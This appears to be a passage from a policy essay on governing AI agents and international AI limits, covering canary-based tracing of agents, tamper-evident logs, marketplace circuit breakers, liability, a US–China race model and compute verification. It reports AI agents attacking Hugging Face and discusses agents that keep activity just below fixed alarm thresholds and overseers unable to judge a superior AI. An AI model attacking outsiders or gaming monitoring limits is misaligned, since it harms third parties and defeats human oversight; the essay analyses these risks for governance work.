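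An ID also helps only if the pharmacy can require one. It cannot turn away every visitor without an ID, because ordinary software has none and people don't need one. Chan and colleagues suggest a separate entrance for agents, with faster access to encourage its use. They also warn that thieves could steal IDs and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Certificates can mislead too. A company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that the sites it had certified were less trustworthy than sites it had not certified.

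Poor identity checks can also make rules affect more people than governments intend. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

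### Tracing an agent that has no ID

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace agents whose owners have not identified them. This is hard because nobody holds all the evidence. A pharmacy that receives an agent's requests can see them but not the account behind them. The company that supplies the agent's model has the account in its logs but cannot see what the agent did to the pharmacy. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators identified the source only when two companies' separate inquiries came together.

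Chocron and colleagues would connect the two halves with a planted signal, which they call a canary. The police, or another body with the authority to ask for a search, would put an unusual product name on a page the agent was about to read. The agent would pass the text to its model, so the name would appear in the supplier's log beside the customer's account. The body that planted the name would then ask suppliers to search a few minutes of logs for it.

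A dishonest owner could have software rewrite each page before it reached the model. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject, layout and style, so removing them would also make the agent perform worse. In their experiments, the simple version detected nearly every agent whose owner was not trying to avoid detection, and the second version remained effective against owners who were.

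The method works only if suppliers keep logs and cooperate, and if the agent is still reading what investigators plant. It does not cover agents that run entirely on their owners' computers. Suppose the comparison site and the rival pharmacy rent their models from AI companies, while the wholesaler has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. The search would find the first two businesses and miss the wholesaler. Investigators might still find the wholesaler by following payments and network records, but Chocron and colleagues argue that this is too slow when agents cause many incidents.

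### Finding out what happened

Once investigators know who owns the agents, they need the agents' records. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a shared log format that would cover an agent's instructions, tool use and the state of its surroundings. They think human-level general intelligence may first emerge from many weaker agents that divide tasks among themselves, so they want to make groups of agents safe as well as individual ones.

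They would store the records in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. Each entry would contain a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone altered an old entry, the code in the next one would no longer match. The ledger can show that nobody has changed a record since the agent made it, but not that the record was complete.

In Lisbon, every owner would still appear blameless even if the logs were accurate and complete, because no agent ever exceeded 40 requests a second. The feedback loop is visible only when someone puts all three logs on one timeline, which no owner can do alone. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that the company running one agent cannot see how that agent's harmful messages affect another company's agent. Someone would need the power to collect all the logs, including any business secrets in them, and a technical standard cannot grant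 that power.

Incident reports could alert such a body. In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to keep evidence, accept reports from outsiders, and tell affected parties and the government when something goes wrong. If OpenAI had followed this advice in July, Hugging Face might have learned sooner who was attacking it.

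However, the agencies' guidance would probably not cover the pharmacy's loss. It defines an incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's policies or controls. The three agents in Lisbon stayed within their owners' limits. The case was also not a "near-miss", which the agencies define as an event that could easily have become such an incident. A definition based on harm to outsiders would include the case, but it would also produce many more reports.

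No AI company monitors a model that runs on its owner's machine, as the wholesaler's agent does, so reports from the people and other agents it affects are especially valuable. Chan and colleagues expect false reports to become a problem as agents learn to write convincing ones. They also found in 2025 that no existing system for reporting AI incidents committed governments or companies to respond.

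### Stopping agents and regulating their markets

An owner can switch off its own agent, but may also have to find other agents that it passed work to. The pharmacy can only refuse requests, which would be enough in this case because it could limit all automated traffic to 80 requests a second and leave room for its customers. Such a limit fails when agents spread harm so thinly across many websites that no site's operator notices anything unusual.

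*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that human supervisors would often react too late because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so limits have to be in place beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues would put these limits in the marketplaces where agents trade. An agent would need a registered ID tied to a legal owner to enter, and it would have to meet minimum safety standards. It would also leave a deposit before taking on risky work. A "circuit breaker" would slow or halt trading when activity rose dangerously fast, as stock exchanges do when prices fall sharply.

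If the pharmacy sold through such a marketplace, the operator would see all 120 of the agents' requests together. It could limit each agent to 25 a second, bringing the total down to 85 and keeping the shop open. No other tool deals so directly with harm caused by a combination of actions that are each acceptable.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest small charges on interactions between agents to discourage pointless ones, but the right price would be hard to set. At a hundredth of a cent per request, an agent that sent 40 requests a second for six hours would owe about €86, which a business might gladly pay. The three agents together sent roughly 2.6 million requests, so a charge that covered the €30,000 loss would have to exceed one cent per request. That rate would make harmless checks expensive on a normal day. A limit on total traffic would work better here, because the requests do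 damage only when there are too many at once.

The wholesaler could avoid all these rules by visiting the pharmacy's own website. A marketplace that can exclude agents still cannot force them to use it. Closing the marketplace off from the outside world would make it safer, but agents are useful largely because they affect that world. Careful agents may also be slower and more expensive than careless ones, so Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that let careful agents charge more.

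Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture the marketplace's controls. Whoever ran the marketplace could decide which businesses may trade and on what terms, so members would need a way to challenge the operator's decisions and replace the operator. The plan is still a research programme, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need to be developed. Related schemes are also proposals, such as *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), which would tie an agent's permission to trade to how well it withstands hostile tests.

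### Deciding who pays

Even if investigators found all three owners and reconstructed the whole Friday, a court would still have to divide the €30,000 loss among them. Courts commonly ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's action. The pharmacy would have stayed open if any one of the three agents had not acted, so by this test each owner caused the entire loss. Yet the pharmacy should not collect €30,000 from each of them, or €90,000 in total.

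Many legal systems let a victim recover the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then pursue the others for their shares. This would help the pharmacy if nobody could find the wholesaler. But it isn't clear that any of the owners did wrong. A limit of 40 requests a second was reasonable for a shop that could handle 100, and no owner knew what the other two had chosen.

Company law can hold a firm responsible as a single legal person without first dividing the blame among its employees. Tomašev and colleagues think the law could do something similar for groups of agents. This might work for agents that a business has assembled to do a job, but the three in Lisbon met by accident and, as a group, have no bank account, directors or registered address. Their owners' deposits would not help either, because an agent would lose its deposit only for malicious or negligent behaviour.

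Insurance is a better fit, since it can pay out even if no one is found at fault. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fund to compensate victims, with higher premiums for riskier agents. Strict liability could also work, making owners pay for harm their agents help to cause even if the owners were careful. With equal shares, each owner would owe €10,000. If the wholesaler could not be identified, lawmakers or courts would have to decide whether the pharmacy loses that third or the other two owners pay €15,000 each. Better logs would not settle this, because it is a question of fairness.

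### Who is supposed to do what

In late 2026 governments and international bodies were moving towards a rough division of this work. As Biometric Update describes it, the UN gives countries a place to coordinate, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments turn them into obligations, and independent evaluators check that companies comply.

The standards work is furthest along. In July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, launched a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, backed by 54 governments. The ITU committee that writes security standards increased its projects on agents from eight to 25 in a year. Poorer countries take part, and 29 of the 42 national delegations at the committee's June meeting came from countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank. But a standard cannot determine who must follow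 it, who checks that they do, or what happens when they don't.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September. He cited the ITU as a model for setting standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. His proposal leaves open whether one country would accept another's evaluations and whether an international body could enforce anything itself.

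The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build political support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting due in May 2027. An informal plenary does not adopt resolutions, so it can't require anyone to give agents IDs or hand over logs. It could still show which governments want a convention and what they would put in it.

The UN's role is in dispute. The Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, although the United States said the panel and the Dialogue exceeded the UN's mandate. In late November, an Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after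 divided vote* (2026) reports that both the United States and the European Union objected. Russia had proposed the draft, which supports the panel and the Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The EU had earlier welcomed the panel, so opposition to the panel alone does not explain the later vote.

Even if all these bodies did their jobs, they could miss the problem in Lisbon. Evaluators would test the three agents separately, and all three would pass. Somebody would also have to test agents together and watch how they interact once they are in use, but the present division of work does not clearly give anyone that task.

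### Whether people can govern what they cannot understand

All these tools work only if the people in charge can understand what they find. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always relied on this unstated assumption. Citizens can judge a government's reasons only if they can follow them, and a parliament can hold an agency to account only if it can tell good work from bad. Rost calls the underlying condition "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of governors and governed.

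He tests the idea on an imagined superintelligent AI to which governments have given a limited task, such as checking compliance with a treaty. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and choose a successor. But if an AI were far more intelligent than its overseers, they could not evaluate its explanations, recognise its mistakes or be confident of replacing it. These checks are normally separate, but here they would fail together because they all depend on people being able to judge what the AI is doing.

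Rost mainly considers an AI that governs people, but he argues that part of the same problem arises when people govern AI, as they would through rules for agent networks. He says people who oversee today's language models already face it. His distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility helps to test this claim. A system is opaque if people lack access to its reasoning or the tools to interpret it. It is incomprehensible if they could not follow the reasoning even with full access. He gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit more crimes. It was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret, but the model was simple.

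Today's agent networks are mostly opaque in this sense. A person can understand how three programs overload a shop if they have access to all three logs. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack were able to use the agents' messages to work out much of what the agents were trying to do. Researchers cannot fully trace the calculations inside a language model, but regulators can often manage without that knowledge, just as doctors used general anaesthetics safely long before anyone could explain in detail how they work.

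Judging agents by their results becomes less reliable when they can adapt to the test. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit that would trigger an alarm, so they propose hidden limits that change. This may work as long as overseers can design tests that agents don't anticipate. Rost's objection would apply in full to agents that could reliably anticipate those tests, or whose plans no investigator could follow even with complete logs and plenty of time.

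A weaker version of the objection already applies. Tomašev and colleagues rely on four layers of defence (market rules, safe individual agents, monitoring and outside regulation), and they say the layers work well together only if their failures are largely unrelated. If each layer independently misses one dangerous event in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. But people cannot read millions of messages, so overseers will have to leave much of the reading to AI, as the Hugging Face investigators did. If all four layers used the same AI model to interpret the evidence, they could miss the same dangerous events, and as many as one in ten might get through. Regulators can reduce this risk now by using different models, having people check samples by hand, and keeping some limits that work even if nobody understands the agents, such as a cap on a website's total traffic.

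## Whether rival states will accept common limits

The tools for tracing and stopping agents work only where governments let someone use them. If a state closes its data centres to inspectors and keeps its companies' logs secret, no one outside it can trace or stop the agents running there. Powerful states have a strong reason to do this, because each may fear that accepting limits would let a rival get ahead.

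### The race as a game

Two governments can both want limits on AI and still end up racing, as a simple game shows. Each country chooses to limit its AI or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The invented scores below show how much each country likes each result, with country A's score first.

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

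Whatever state B does, state A scores one point more by racing: 4 instead of 3 if B limits its AI, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had limited their AI. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both governments are careful and well informed.

An agreement can change the result if cheating is penalized. Suppose B detects cheating with probability d, and A loses F points if caught. If A races in secret, it can expect 4 − d × F points, while keeping the agreement gives it 3. Limiting is therefore stable when d × F is at least 1. If F is 2, B must detect at least half of all violations. If F is 4, a quarter is enough, and if F is less than 1, even certain detection won't deter A.

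If A breaks the agreement and B responds by racing too, both countries drop from 3 points to 1 in the next round. A loses those 2 points because the agreement has ended, so no world police force has to punish it. B's threat to race is believable because B would be better off racing anyway once A has started.

Meeting the threshold exactly, though, leaves no room for distrust. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping the agreement, and suppose a state caught cheating is penalized only if the other side was complying. Limiting then gives A an expected score of 3p, and racing gives it p(4 − d × F) + (1 − p). Limiting is at least as good when p × d × F is at least 1. With F at 2 and a detection rate of one half, A would have to be certain that B would comply. If inspectors caught 80% of violations and F stayed at 2, A could accept limits if it thought B was at least 63% likely to comply.

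When detection is weak, a state can join a treaty and secretly break it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments could not inspect the plant.

### Where the game is too simple

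In the game, B discovers a violation after one round. Suppose instead that A gains an extra point in each of three years before B notices. The expected penalty for cheating would then have to reach 3, so a penalty of 2 could not deter A even if B were certain to find out eventually. Slow detection is a serious problem for AI, where leads are short. If Scher and colleagues are right that an American pause might last only six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, inspectors who need a year to find a secret project would find it too late.

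A decisive lead would be worse, because a country strong enough to ignore its rivals could also ignore their penalties. Cheating would no longer hurt it, and the reward would be far larger than 4. Nobody knows whether AI can give a country such a lead, but governments that believe it can will act on that belief. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

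The game also assumes that both governments think an unrestrained race would be bad. A government that doubts the danger, or expects to win, might give a race 3 points or more and see no reason to negotiate. President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good" while granting that it has "some bad elements", VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".)

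Greater fear would have the opposite effect. If both governments thought that a lone racer would probably lose control of its own system, they might score that outcome 2 instead of 4. Even without a penalty, limiting would then be the best response to a rival who limits, and each side would only need confidence that the other would do the same. Convincing evidence of danger might do more for an agreement than harsher penalties.

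### What inspectors could check

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first treaty limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. They limited launchers because satellites could see silos and submarines, but they did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count inside a missile. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, adding thousands over the following decade. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because the things easiest to count are only part of what makes a country's AI powerful.

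Chips are the easiest part to count because they are physical objects and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading ones. An inspectorate could record new chips as they left the factory, but finding those already in use would be much harder. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The width of that range shows how poorly governments track chips now. Running together at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, 140,000 chips would reach the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement, 10²⁴ operations, in about two hours.

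A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take less than ten milliseconds there and back, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built such software, which customers could choose to install. The method gives a rough location and does not show what the chip is computing or for whom.

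Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and the electricity supplier knows how much power the site uses. But 1,000 chips need only about 1.4 megawatts, comparable to a large hospital, and could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, though reaching 10²⁶ would take them more than three years. Monitoring power use could therefore help to enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but would do little to enforce one as low as MIRI's.

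Inspectors would also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre were doing. One method is for the developer to keep records of its work and for inspectors to rerun the calculations from randomly chosen moments on trusted machines in the same building, so that the model never has to leave the site. If the results match, the records for those moments are probably accurate. If a developer secretly used 5% of its computing time for a forbidden project, each random check would have a 95% chance of missing it, but 60 independent checks would have only about a 5% chance of all missing it. This method works only on chips that the inspectors know about.

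Experts are fairly optimistic that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely separate methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. They think these methods could back one another up, but several need much more research before rival governments could rely on them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology, although some would require heavy investment in equipment. Governments would therefore have to either sign an agreement with weaker checks at first or wait for better ones.

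Algorithms leave almost no physical trace, because a researcher can carry a better training method in her head. As with the warheads, a country could obey a limit on chips and still use better algorithms to get more from each one. Even with the interviews and whistleblower schemes that MIRI suggests, inspectors could never be sure they had found all of this research.

Developers can hide small training runs among ordinary computing, especially on rented machines. The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions that also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. A chip can stay in an approved building in an approved country and still be used by a customer the rules are meant to exclude. China is also trying to build its own chips and has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it can buy under licence.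 Bessent thinks it is many years behind, but as Chinese factories catch up, the sales records of American and Taiwanese companies will cover a smaller share of China's chips, and outsiders will need Beijing's permission to count the rest.

Copies of trained models are the hardest to control. DeepSeek-R1 has about 670 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector could watch a company delete a model but could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. The developer of an open-weight model could not recall the copies that others had downloaded.

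None of these checks would reveal a case like the overloaded Lisbon pharmacy. To learn about one, a foreign government would have to trust the logs and incident reports that another state supplied.

### Bess's five obstacles

Even good verification requires governments to let foreigners inspect some of their most valuable facilities. Western European states accepted more intrusion than that after centuries of war. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel industries, which they would have needed to fight each other again, under a common authority. That arrangement grew into the European Union. Bess (2022), in *How to Escape the Sovereignty Trap*, a chapter of *Planet in Peril*, thinks its history shows how cooperation that benefits everyone can build up over time. But he gives five reasons why the world cannot simply copy it:

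- The world's nations differ much more in culture and politics than Europe's do.
- The gap between rich and poor is far wider worldwide and harder to close.
- Rapid globalisation has caused a backlash and brought to power leaders who want to retreat behind national walls.
- The institutions that might bring cultures closer together, such as UNESCO, are fairly weak.
- Racism and hostility to foreigners are rising in many countries.

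These are obstacles to integration, in which states permanently give up part of their sovereignty, and they matter less for a narrow agreement between rivals. The Soviet Union and the United States had very different political systems and much prejudice against each other, yet they limited missile launchers because both gained from doing so. Counting AI chips would likewise not require Americans and Chinese to develop a shared culture.

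The backlash against globalisation is the most immediate of the five because it affects even modest agreements. A leader who has promised voters to reject "globalist" rules will find it hard to admit inspectors, whatever they are allowed to see. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, which will weaken an institution Bess already considered weak. The gap between rich and poor would matter more if Washington and Beijing wanted other countries to join their agreement. A country with hardly any advanced chips might reasonably ask why it should promise to stay behind.

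Bess still thinks that states can dismantle national sovereignty step by step, as European states did. But American troops protected Western Europe throughout the early decades of integration, so France and West Germany did not have to rely on each other alone for their safety. The United States and China have no stronger ally that could reassure them both in the same way.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

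The UN General Assembly created two permanent forums on AI in August 2025, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's experts serve as individuals and assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. Their mandate covers only non-military AI, and they may inform policy but not prescribe it. The United States and one other country voted against appointing them, and 74 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote.

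The panel cannot inspect a laboratory or make a company hand over data, but it could still influence the race by changing how governments see the danger. Scientists did something similar for climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a framework treaty two years later, though emissions continued to rise. The AI panel will struggle to have the same effect in Washington while the US government rejects its mandate.

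The panel can also help countries judge one another's safety tests. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that a paper from the panel stressed the value of testing models in local languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A government can't assume a model that passed safety tests in English or Chinese will behave equally well in local languages.

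All UN members can join the Global Dialogue, which makes it more inclusive than any club of rich countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first session had never taken part in a discussion of AI. The session was held over two days in Geneva in July 2026, after months of consultations on several continents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The summary records the discussion, so it has no signatories and imposes no enforceable duties.

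The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when new co-chairs are to work towards "common understandings" on the most important areas. Joris de Mooij, who wrote the Center's analysis, thinks that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than what every participant already accepts. Protecting children was a recurring theme in Geneva. Governments can support this worthwhile aim without giving up any lead in AI, so agreement on it would be little evidence that they are willing to stop racing.

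### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China can change the AI race more than any other pair of countries, and they have begun to talk about it. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials held the first session in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

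The two governments formally announced the dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. They also agreed to set up a channel to contact each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised another exchange on "SI" by November, while China's State Council promised one on "AI" in November. Neither passage limits what a country may build, grants a right to inspect or sets a penalty.

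On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would be useful even without a treaty, because governments that test models in the same way can understand each other's results.

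It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither VOA nor the Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The governments may have meant the leaders' conversation to serve as the exchange. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites the Chinese state news agency. Trump said both leaders favoured safeguards, at least minimal ones. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

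The meeting produced one understanding that sounds like a common limit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule. A system that picks targets for a single drone might break the first version and comply with the second. VOA points out that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

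Such a promise would be very hard to check. An inspector could confirm that a launch system has a button for a human to press, but not that the person pressing it will think for themselves in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The promise may still have some value if generals on both sides take it seriously when they design their procedures.

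The incident channel looks more practical. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might suspect the US government. Through the channel, US officials could say which company owned the agents and what it was doing to stop them. Each government would have an interest in telling the truth, because a false alarm could hurt both. Such a channel can work without inspectors, but each government needs officials who can quickly find out what its own companies' agents have done.

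Linking AI to trade could also help enforce a future agreement. The Straits Times reports that the two governments plan to agree on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods in each direction. If either side could suspend such cuts after a serious violation, it could punish cheating without relying on military strength. But a quarrel about soybeans or steel could then interrupt talks about AI safety. The Americans also continue to use chip restrictions to preserve their lead. They tightened the restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect the competition.

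### Paris and Bridgetown

France tried a broader approach that directly involved companies. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron held an online meeting of governments and AI developers that produced the Paris Call for AI Security. According to Libnanews (2026), seven companies signed a common text, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go in a public directory.

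Finland's president confirmed his country's support for the declaration, and the prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting. Libnanews does not mention the United States or China, and Washington had already declined to join France's related plan for the G7. The call remains open to new supporters. The French announcement set no timetable or sanctions, so a company that broke its promise would face few consequences beyond embarrassment.

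The public directory could nevertheless make later agreements easier to check. If companies publish comparable results, outsiders can notice when a new model is more dangerous than its developer claimed or when a company stops reporting. But someone would have to decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and the most worrying ones often will be. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. This makes it easier for governments to join but harder to compare their results.

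Two weeks later, on 23 November, the United Nations and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Political interest was certainly high by then. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. (The Center on International Cooperation's count was 128.)

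The summit's hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to work with AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also sought support for an international initiative to keep the most capable models under human control. Berliner Zeitung describes the Call as a political appeal without firm funding. When the summit closed, it was unclear which governments would formally support the Call, and neither Washington nor Beijing had shown any sign of committing to it.

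Guterres went further, asking states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" with independent and credible oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Independent experts would evaluate advanced models, and countries would report serious incidents across borders. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wants to help national systems work together through common terms and comparable assessments, without requiring identical laws everywhere.

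Such a framework would suit governments that already want to cooperate. A shared definition of a serious incident, for example, would help Brazil and Kenya warn each other about the same faulty agent. It would be less useful against a government that hides an incident to protect its leading company. "Independent oversight" could mean anything from a yearly expert report to inspectors with access to data centres, so governments can support the phrase without agreeing on which they would accept.

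A year is also very little time to reach a strong agreement. The summit's organisers reportedly left military AI off the agenda, though Guterres repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed those weapons in Geneva since 2014, and shortly before the summit they extended the talks to 2028. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor would have to take up the work almost at once.

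The obvious place for that successor to seek agreement on principles is the Global Dialogue in May 2027, and Britain wants AI to be a priority when it leads the G20 that year. Governments could probably finish a statement of principles by November 2027, since most have signed similar ones before. Inspections would depend mainly on the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. They could begin with something small, such as letting each other's experts observe a safety test. This would reveal little about either country's best models and give both some practice in checking whether the other keeps a promise.

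## Whether public rules can bind the companies that own the systems

If the United States and China agreed on limits, they would still have to make private companies comply. A few firms own the most capable models and the data centres that run them, and employ many of the people who understand how both work.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly data centres and the equipment inside them, according to a *Financial Times* count after their first-quarter results. At that rate, the four companies would spend the UN's regular budget for the year, about $3.45 billion, in less than two days. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies that test advanced models, has about £66 million a year, roughly what the companies would spend in an hour.

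A regulator doesn't need the same resources as the companies it regulates. Bank supervisors spend far less than banks do, but they can demand documents and, as a last resort, close a bank. Few AI regulators have comparable powers, and they compete for staff with companies that can pay much more. As a result, companies pay for much of the scrutiny they receive. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, more than twice the British institute's budget.

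The magazine also points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was critical, but it was about OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so it doesn't show how METR would treat Anthropic.

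### Slowing down alone

A developer that pauses while its rivals carry on soon has the worse product. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, after a six-week pause, rivals' models could handle tasks about 27% longer than the paused company's could. The difference would be about 67% after 90 days, and after six months the rivals' tasks would be nearly three times as long. A business choosing a coding agent would notice a gap of that size, even though customers don't buy task length as such.

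Anthropic has told investors much the same, warning in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Appeals to conscience have done little to counter this pressure. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no laboratory paused.

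Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks the market already gives companies a reason to be careful, because customers will not buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. This argument applies to a model that deletes its owner's files, but much less to one that harms outsiders such as Hugging Face.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies with what he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that are visible and fairly cheap, but a long delay to a flagship model is neither, and Amodei himself now wants legislation.

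### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

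The signatories wanted to be able to brake if necessary, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* puts it, but they did not ask anyone to stop. This helps explain how people with very different views could sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

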